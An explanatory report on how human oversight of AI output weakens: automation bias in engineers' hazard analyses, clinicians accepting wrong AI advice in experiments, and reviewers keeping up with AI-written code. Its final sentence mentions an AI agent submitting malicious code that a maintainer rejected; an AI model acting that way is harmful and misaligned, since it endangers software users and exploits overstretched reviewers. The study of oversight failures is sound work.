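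Distrust and reduced effort can occur together. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people gave AI predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also worked less hard when the AI's confidence was high. An engineer who behaved this way might delete a correct hazard from an AI's draft and still not search for hazards missing from the draft.

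### Siddique's four arrangements

Siddique's example of an engineer who does worse with an AI draft than alone comes from a mathematical model that combines several of these mechanisms. It compares four ways of dividing the work between engineers and an AI by quality, the share of real safety issues that appear in the final analysis. The engineer's unaided share is again *h* = 0.85, and the AI's is *m* = 0.65.

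The example uses the first arrangement, in which the AI drafts and the engineer reviews, retaining only a fraction *r* of the usual ability to find issues:

quality = *m* + (1 − *m*)*rh*

Siddique calculates *r* by multiplying four factors: 0.8 for the narrowed frame, 0.3 for the effort left for searching, 0.7 for the share of findings the engineer keeps when the AI lacks them, and 0.6 for the 40% cut in time. The product is about 0.10, which gives the quality of 68%.

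A second option is for *k* engineers and the AI to work separately, without seeing each other's results, before a lead analyst merges their lists:

quality = 1 − *s* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *h*)ᵏ(1 − *m*)

Here *s* is the share of issues that nobody finds because everyone has the same blind spot, and *ρ* (rho) sets how strongly the misses are linked. Siddique assumes that *ρ* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.12, which gives a quality of 88% with three engineers.

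Alternatively, engineers can do all the safety reasoning and use AI only for clerical tasks such as formatting and cross-referencing standards. The danger is that someone mistakes a judgement for a clerical task, as can happen when an AI selects accident reports. If this happens with probability *ε* (epsilon) and affects a share *δ* (delta) of the issues, then:

quality = *h*(1 − *εδ*)

With *ε* = 0.03 and *δ* = 0.5, quality is 84%, slightly below what the engineer achieves alone. Delegating saves 30% of the time spent on clerical work.

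Finally, the engineer can complete an analysis and then ask the AI what is missing:

quality = *h* + (1 − *h*)*c*(1 − *v*)*m*

The engineer accepts 70% of the AI's correct new findings (*c* = 0.7). *v* = 0.3 is how much the engineer's list narrows the AI's search, since an LLM can also anchor on a person's draft. Quality is 90%, the highest of the four.

The model counts only missing issues, not false hazards or wrong severity ratings. It also assumes that reviewers keep everything the AI gets right, which the radiologists' behaviour gives reason to doubt.

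### Checking the figures

The model's parameters are assumptions, but some of its results also change when one recalculates them from its own equations.

Siddique says that letting the AI draft first would match the engineer working alone if the AI could find 74% of the issues, but the equation gives 84% with the stated values. To break even at 74%, the reviewer would have to find about 42% of what the AI missed, whereas the example assumes under 9%. A company that relied on the 74% figure might adopt an AI well before it reaches the 84% that the equation requires.

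The comparison between 68% and 88% is also uneven, because the first figure is for one engineer and the second is for three. The figures are 68% and 84% with one engineer in each arrangement, and 73% and 88% with three. The 73% may be too high, because it was calculated as if the three reviewers were independent of each other, although they have all read the same draft.

Most of the benefit in the 88% result comes from the extra engineers. Under the same blind-spot assumptions, three engineers without AI would also reach about 88%, and the AI adds less than 0.2 percentage points. Adding more engineers could not raise the result above 88%, because in this model no one can find the other 12% of issues.

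The 84% figure for one engineer is also inconsistent, because an engineer who finds 85% of the issues alone cannot end up with 84% after adding someone else's list. This happens because Siddique includes shared blind spots when people work independently but leaves them out of the engineer's solo score. Applying the same equation to an engineer working alone gives about 78%, so an independent AI analysis adds roughly seven points.

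Time makes a larger difference. Siddique's text applies the time cut to both independent analysis and the human-first arrangement, but the equations for them leave it out. The last two columns below show the results for every arrangement recalculated for one engineer, first with full time and then with the 40% cut. Siddique does not apply a cut to clerical use, so its row is only for comparison.

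| Arrangement | Siddique's figure | One engineer, full time | One engineer, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| AI drafts first | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Independent analysis | 88% (three engineers) | 84% | 76% |
| AI for clerical tasks only | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Engineer first, then AI | 90% | 90% | 67% |

The human-first arrangement beats AI-first by 20 points with full time, but the two are almost level with 40% less time. Cutting time by more than about 8% brings the human-first result below the 85% that an unhurried engineer achieves alone. Siddique expects managers to cut less time from independent analysis, about 15%, because its design makes the need for time easier to see, but nobody has tested that either.

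The time cut also changes the comparison with using no AI. An engineer given 60% of the time finds 51% of the issues alone and 68% with an AI draft. A company that plans to reduce the hours anyway could therefore catch more issues by using the draft, though still fewer than if it gave the engineer enough time.

These results depend on the assumption that 30% of the effort produces 30% of the findings. In practice, engineers probably find the obvious hazards early and the obscure ones late. If each hour of searching instead uncovered the same proportion of the remaining hazards, the AI-first result would rise from 68% to about 71%. The change is small because the reviewer still finds little under the other assumptions.

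### What survives the corrections

With the same number of people and the same time, independent analysis still does better than AI-first review in every version of the calculation. This follows almost directly from Siddique's assumptions, which give AI-first reviewers three handicaps that independent analysts do not have. The model is therefore more useful for working out how large the handicaps would have to be than for proving that they exist.

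In the example, AI-first review matches the engineer working alone if the reviewer retains about two thirds of their unaided ability to find issues. Under Siddique's assumptions, the reviewer retains only one tenth, but far milder assumptions would also make AI-first review worse than the engineer working alone. If each of the four factors were 0.9, their product would be 0.66, just below the break-even point. Several small effects could therefore cancel the AI's contribution even if none of them were obvious to the engineer.

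Skitka's flight experiment gives a rough measured value for *r*. Aided students noticed 59% of the events that the aid missed, while unaided students noticed 97% of them, so the aided group retained about 61% of the unaided detection rate. With *r* = 0.61 in Siddique's example, AI-first review finds 83% of the issues, two points below the engineer alone, compared with 17 points below in the original calculation. The students were watching gauges for a few seconds at a time and had no manager cutting their hours, so the value could be quite different for hazard analysis.

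The AI's detection rate matters just as much. If the AI found 80% of the issues instead of 65%, an engineer who retained 61% of their ability while reviewing its work would bring the total to 90%, five points more than the engineer would find alone. This assumes that the issues the AI misses are no harder for the engineer to find than the rest. If they are harder, the advantage shrinks and could disappear.

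## How often do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Clinicians who were given wrong AI advice in experiments still reached the right answer in 20% to 89% of cases. Medicine has more controlled evidence on this question than other safety-critical fields. Researchers can collect cases with known answers, choose the advice each clinician sees, and count the errors that get through.

Some of these experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice, and others compare it with no advice. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly alone, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The doctor's accuracy is 25 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, but only 10 of those points are harm from the wrong advice. The other 15 are the missing benefit of correct advice. An experiment that doesn't also test doctors without advice can't separate the two.

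### The first experiments

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the tool, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, a larger drop than among very experienced radiologists. The experiment didn't test the radiologists without suggestions, so part of the drop may reflect the loss of correct help rather than the influence of wrong suggestions.

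*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. In the study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from American hospitals reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from a standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

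Since then, researchers have studied written advice from LLMs, the mistakes of a commercial mammography product, and a tool that gets worse during use. They have also tried safeguards, such as asking clinicians to record their own judgement first.

### A tool that breaks down during use

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI tool malfunctioning. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from the AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand. The recommendations were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For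 the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so 58% accuracy in that block means participants overrode 58% of the AI's errors. Someone guessing at random would have overridden about half.

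Few participants realised that the tool was failing. After the experiment, six of the 48 (12.5%) said without prompting that its reliability had declined, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants had overridden many individual recommendations without concluding that the tool was broken. A doctor in that position would probably keep using it and have no reason to report it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to spot a malfunction, because they can track results across many patients.

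The experiment also tested judgement-first review by having a randomly chosen half of the participants record their own judgement before they saw the AI's. The researchers expected this group to catch more errors, but in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's recommendation first. The two groups' results followed significantly different patterns across the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the gap in the last block alone is only about 1.7 times its standard error. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that judging first didn't help than that it made people less accurate.

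The judgement-first group's first answers are the experiment's only unaided baseline. These answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, but from the second block onwards, participants' accuracy with AI was below this baseline. In the last block, anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one. The mismatched displays probably don't explain these switches, because participants saw the same displays when they gave their first answers. Still, Schlicker and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the effects of the mismatch and the wrong advice.

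Participants in this group also became less confident in their first answers, although these were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. If they are right, an accuracy figure that was once correct could make reviewers less likely to notice that a tool has since become less accurate.

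In the first block, participants made the opposite mistake, rejecting too many correct recommendations. The AI was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting everything it recommended. Their 81% accuracy means that they rejected between 9% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught its one error. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than the unaided baseline, so whether their oversight was effective depends on which comparison is used.

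Although the paper calls all the participants physicians, 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students and 19 were residents working under supervision. The researchers found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced doctors, the study could easily have missed an effect. The unaided baseline covers just 24 people, and the researchers did not measure how well the other group performed alone. Participants also had no patient to examine, no vital signs and very little medical history. Fuller information might have helped them catch the AI's errors.

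### Wrong advice from language models

Training clinicians to use AI does not prevent these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

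The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations that half of the physicians received. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The scores are averages over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the wrong advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points each.

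No group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than they would have been alone. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem even though it did not eliminate it.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. An LLM wrote each case as a text report, and two radiologists edited the reports and agreed on the correct answers. Each case had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. Residents in their first three years chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their correct choices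 fell from 23 out of 25 to 12 out of 25. Residents in their fourth and fifth years chose correctly in 90.7% of cases when the estimate was correct and 89.3% when it was wrong.

The wrong estimates may have been easy for the senior residents to recognise. The estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the senior residents' median confidence in them was 1 out of 5. More of them might have missed a smaller error. The residents also read descriptions of scans, so they did not have to find a tumour in an image.

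### Does experience protect clinicians?

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experienced readers were also better at resisting the AI's false alarms. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. The table lists their results alongside those of the two breast-imaging experiments. For the brain scans, it shows how often readers rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had flagged an aneurysm that was not there.

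| Task | Group | Comparison | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | Inexperienced | 79.7% (correct advice) | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% (correct advice) | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% (correct advice) | 45.5% |
| Choosing the next step from breast-imaging reports | Years 1–3 of training | 77.3% (correct advice) | 45.3% |
| | Years 4–5 of training | 90.7% (correct advice) | 89.3% |
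| Clearing brain scans | Inexperienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% (no AI) | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% (no AI) | 63.3% |

In all three experiments, wrong advice affected the least experienced group most. This is a problem for hospitals, because junior staff who work without a specialist also have the most to gain from correct advice. However, the evidence that experience fully protects clinicians is weak. The results for very experienced readers of brain scans come from only 30 readings, and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study still followed many wrong suggestions.

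### Missed findings and false alarms

In a 2026 mammography experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

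The readers therefore retained about 55% of their unaided ability to find what the AI had missed. That is close to the 61% for the students in Skitka's flight simulator, although the radiologists were doing familiar work and had no joystick task to distract them. In Siddique's example of AI-first review, 55% would mean finding 81% of the safety issues, compared with 85% for the engineer alone. The 55% is a rough estimate because it is based on ten readers and 14 missed cancers.

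Eye-tracking showed that, with AI, the readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the drop in detection, so the readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases, the AI marked something suspicious in a woman who did not have cancer. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases without AI and 39% with it. The tool marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so some false alarms had low scores. On one normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

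Readers can also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion that came from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI gave the first opinion (80.8% versus 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

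### Do explanations help?

Clinicians might notice when an AI's reasoning is bad if they can see why it reached its conclusion. Regulatory guidance has called for explanations for this reason, and Jabbour and colleagues tested the idea by showing about half of the clinicians image-based explanations with the AI's predictions. The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

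The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician still had to realize that bone density was a poor reason to diagnose a lung problem and decide to disregard the prediction.

Explanations may add little even when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. With visual explanations added, accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

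In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or became worse after they saw a biased LLM response. Reading the model's reasoning afterwards did not reduce this effect. The estimates of its size are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval of 7 to 6,921 for one odds ratio. The physicians tended to rate the biased responses neutrally or negatively, but as with the Greek teachers who marked exercises, a poor opinion of the AI did not prevent the effect.

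Highlighting the relevant evidence had a similarly limited effect on nurses. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe testing 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the risk of an emergency, with AI annotations that highlighted important data, or with both. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

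Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A 100% decline would mean that participants showed no more concern for emergencies than for other patients, and a larger decline would mean that they showed less. Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change the results. The harm extended to some patients whom participants had assessed easily without AI. These figures describe the AI at its best and worst, and nearly all the participants were students, so the figures do not predict performance on a typical night on a ward.

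A direct warning about a doubtful answer may work better than an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

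A warning shows physicians which recommendation to examine, whereas an explanation leaves them to find the flaw. But the researchers had planted the errors, so the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Warnings could help less with errors that models make on their own, since different LLMs may share them.

### Errors in messages and visit notes

Clinicians also review AI-drafted text, such as replies to patients and appointment notes, and often change it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients, in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time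 replying. They kept the pleasantries but made substantive edits.

Clinicians can override the AI often and still miss many of its mistakes. A doctor might shorten a draft and correct its tone but leave in a wrong dose. Studies of drafted messages commonly measure how much text changed and how long the reply was, neither of which shows how many errors reached the patient. The drafts do contain errors that could matter. In a simulated study of eye care in the same systematic review, between 54% and 90% of GPT-4's replies to patients were appropriate, depending on the specialty. The rest gave wrong recommendations, included incorrect information or left information out.

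AI tools that write visit notes have similar problems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that reviews of these tools have found omissions, statements attributed to the wrong person, and invented details, and that none of the tools was consistently free of errors. The doctor who saw the patient can check the note against their own memory, at least for a while, but a colleague who reads it a year later cannot tell if it left out, for example, the patient's mention of chest pain.

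### Weighing the benefits against the harms

AI that is mostly right can considerably improve clinicians' performance, and some of the best evidence comes from trials in real patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two trials of AI that marks suspicious growths during a colonoscopy. With AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial with 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one with 1,058. Neither trial measured whether fewer people developed or died of cancer. AI-supported mammography screening has also increased cancer detection, though it changes both who reads each image and what the reader sees.

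The AI's help is easier to check during a colonoscopy than in a written diagnosis, because the AI marks a spot while the camera is still there and the doctor can look again within seconds. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These physicians evidently failed to use many correct answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which physicians did improve modestly with GPT-4, so the first result may not hold for other tasks.

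*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions ten times as likely. (This presumably means the odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.) Incorrect AI recommendations made the same professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues' figures allow a rough calculation of how much bad advice would cancel the benefit of good advice. Let *g* be the gain from the standard model, *c* the cost of the biased model, and *p* the share of cases in which clinicians meet the biased model. The gain and the cost cancel out when (1 − *p*)*g* = *pc*, which gives:

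*p* = *g* / (*g* + *c*)

Without explanations, *g* is 2.9 points and *c* is 11.3, so the break-even point is about 20% of cases. With explanations, *g* is 4.4 and *c* is 9.1, so the break-even point is about 33%. Below the break-even point, clinicians would be more accurate on average with AI than without it.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the true values are so uncertain. At the ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the group without explanations, the break-even point could be as low as 3% or as high as 42%. The break-even point also varies between tasks. In the prescribing experiment with medical students, computer advice would have had to be wrong more than half the time to do net harm.

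A hospital also cannot compare the 20% directly with its own tool's error rate, because *p* measures how often clinicians meet a model with a systematic bias. The standard model makes mistakes too, and the gain of 2.9 points already reflects their effect. The formula assumes that each biased prediction does the same harm however common such predictions are. In practice, clinicians might check less when bad advice is rare and ignore the tool altogether when it is frequent.

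An average can also hide harm to a particular group of patients. If a tool is biased only for patients over 80, and they make up a tenth of admissions, the hospital's overall accuracy could rise while those patients receive worse diagnoses than before. The average also counts every wrong diagnosis equally, although some delay treatment by an hour and others are fatal.

### Are the error rates in these experiments realistic?

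Clinicians in most of these experiments met far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a tool. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in Dratsch and colleagues' main set and half the time in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, and some physicians in the Pakistani trial received errors in half of their cases. Disease is also unusually common in such studies. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds cancer in roughly five or six women per thousand.

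Studies with high AI error rates exaggerate the damage to average performance. Jabbour and colleagues showed each clinician three standard and three biased predictions. When the predictions came without explanations, this mix lowered average performance by 4.2 points. If only 5% of the predictions were biased and each type had the same effect, average performance would rise by 2.2 points. Even if biased predictions did twice as much damage when they were rare, the gain would still be about 1.6 points.

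But high error rates probably make clinicians look better at catching each error. A doctor who has just seen several obvious mistakes has more reason to check the next recommendation carefully than one who has used a reliable tool for months, and the low-prevalence effect may also make rare errors easier to miss. This bias may be modest, however. Most of Schlicker and colleagues' participants did not notice the AI's decline even when it was wrong ten times in a row, so frequent errors may not alert people as much as expected.

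Other features of the experiments could make clinicians look worse. Nobody's health was at stake, and participants usually could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. But clinicians in hospitals also face fatigue, interruptions and time pressure, so it is unclear whether they catch more or fewer errors at work than in experiments.

Some evidence comes from patient care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. They caught about 75% of the errors, compared with 58% in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap to the setting.

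## Can reviewers keep up with AI-written software?

At one company that adopted AI coding tools, the number of proposed software changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. By the end, almost a third of the changes received no human review. Researchers know much less about how many defects reviewers missed, at that company or elsewhere, and there is even less evidence about software that can injure people.

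### What code review and testing are for

In a code review, a programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, and a second programmer comments on it, asks for corrections or approves it. Someone then merges the approved change into the main code. If the change causes trouble later, a developer can revert it, which restores the previous version.

Testing runs the code and compares what it does with what it should do. For example, a test can confirm that the elder-care robot's arm slows when the sensor detects someone half a metre away. A reviewer might ask what the arm does if the sensor stops working, a case that the tests may leave out. Tests catch other problems that reviewers easily overlook, such as a calculation that finishes a fraction of a second too late.

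According to *Generation and Verification*, engineers working on safety-critical car software review every change, trace it to a written requirement and check it against coding standards before they commit it. One requirement in the paper calls for a function to confirm that engine speed stays between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. The code cites the requirement by number, so a reviewer can compare the two.

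AI mainly speeds up the writing of software. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, a full-time reviewer can keep up with four authors. If AI cuts the writing to one hour and the review still takes an hour, the same reviewer can keep up with only one author.

### A company where output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. The study analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

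| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI probably did not cause all of that increase; the researchers' main estimate is that it raised output by a factor of about 1.5. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests, and the pull requests were longer.

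The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Because there were more reviewers, the number of pull requests with human comments still rose, by roughly two thirds. The number without any rose about fourfold, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. (These multiples combine the growth in volume with the rounded shares in the table, so they are approximate.)

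Silent approvals could have increased because reviewers were short of time or because the code got better, since a reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong may also approve it without comment. A shortage of time fits the evidence better. AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

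Merged pull requests that received written human comments also took longer to finish after the surge. Before it, nine in ten were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all merged pull requests recovered, but largely because fewer of them received written human comments.

### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

Developers merged 91% of pull requests before the target and 85% at the end, a rate He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not conclude that review still worked.

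The merge rate is the less useful of the two figures, because lenient reviewers will merge most changes whether or not the changes are good. A revert at least shows that somebody found a problem. But it also depends on that discovery. Let *d* be the share of changes with a serious defect, *b* the share of those defects that reviewers miss, and *n* the chance that someone later notices a missed defect and reverts the change. Then:

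revert rate = *dbn*

The revert rate can stay the same even when reviewers miss more defects. In an invented example, 5% of changes have a serious defect, reviewers miss 40% of them, and developers later revert half of the defective changes that got through, so the revert rate is 1%. If reviewers miss 80% instead, but developers revert only a quarter because fewer people understand the code, the revert rate is still 1%, although twice as many defects have reached the product. He and colleagues did not measure the defect rate, the share of defects reviewers missed, or the share of those later reverted.

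The revert rate also depends on the number of pull requests. In the researchers' model, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer submits 1.4 times as many reverts as before but 1.8 times as many pull requests, so the revert rate fell while the number of reverts rose. A company selling office software may care mostly about the rate, but in a car or a medical device, every additional serious defect is another chance of an injury, even if the rate is falling.

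Developers often repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. In the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (where a project's code is stored). They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general.

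*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found only limited differences between AI-involved and human-written code after seven days but pronounced differences over longer periods, so a week may be too short to compare them.

### What reviewers do with AI-written changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub received no review. That figure partly reflects which projects the agents contributed to. In projects with both AI and human authors, 29% of AI-written pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of human-written ones.

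Based on counts from Duma and colleagues, at least one human reviewed 30% of the AI-written pull requests in those shared projects and 31% of the human-written ones. About 26% of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Excluding those instructions and commands to other automated tools, humans left about 0.6 comments per reviewed AI-written pull request and 1.1 per reviewed human-written one. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks".

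Changes that a person and an AI write together may get the least attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests of this kind received no outside review or comment. Colleagues may assume that the human author has already checked the AI's part. The author may well have, but is not an independent reviewer.

Other studies find more discussion of AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from humans. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny, or that the reviewer had to repeat an instruction until the agent followed it.

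Reviewers also say they divide their time differently. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 respondents ranked eight review activities from most to least time spent. Writing feedback fell from an average rank of about 5.3 for human-written changes to 6.1 for AI-written ones. The ranks do not show whether the total time went up or down.

### How many defects escape?

Most of the large software studies rely on traces that defects leave in a project's history. Unlike the medical experiments, these studies did not plant errors, so they cannot measure a miss rate. Their results are mixed.

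*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted pull requests from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as those from humans. They reverted pull requests from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, about 1.3 times as often as human ones. Revert rates for three other agents did not differ detectably from the human rate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted commits (saved changes) from Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than human commits.

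These are good results for AI-written code, but developers may give AI the safer work. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement*, commits with AI-involved code touched fewer files and were less common in the 30 days before a release. A small change made well before a release is less likely to cause an emergency, whoever writes it.

Some researchers measure how long code lasts before someone modifies it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed 854,139 lines of agent and human code in 88 ways to see how much the results depend on the method. When they treated every line as independent, Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. But lines in the same project often change together. After they allowed for that, only three of the 22 comparisons showed a difference, no more than chance would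 produce. Code from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

An earlier study found that AI-written code received bug fixes at 1.49 times the rate of human-written code. When Rahman and colleagues applied the study's design to their own data, the result depended on how they classified the reason for each change. How long a line of code survives is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since it may last for years because it is correct or because nobody has looked at it.

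Inspecting the merged code directly gives a less favourable picture. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated quality checker on 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and projects had merged. Most of the new problems it flagged made the code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. The study shows that merged AI code can contain serious defects, but it had no human-written fixes for comparison, so it does not show that AI-written fixes contain more of them than human-written ones.

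Reviewers do stop some dangerous changes, if only narrowly. In a 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent had submitted.

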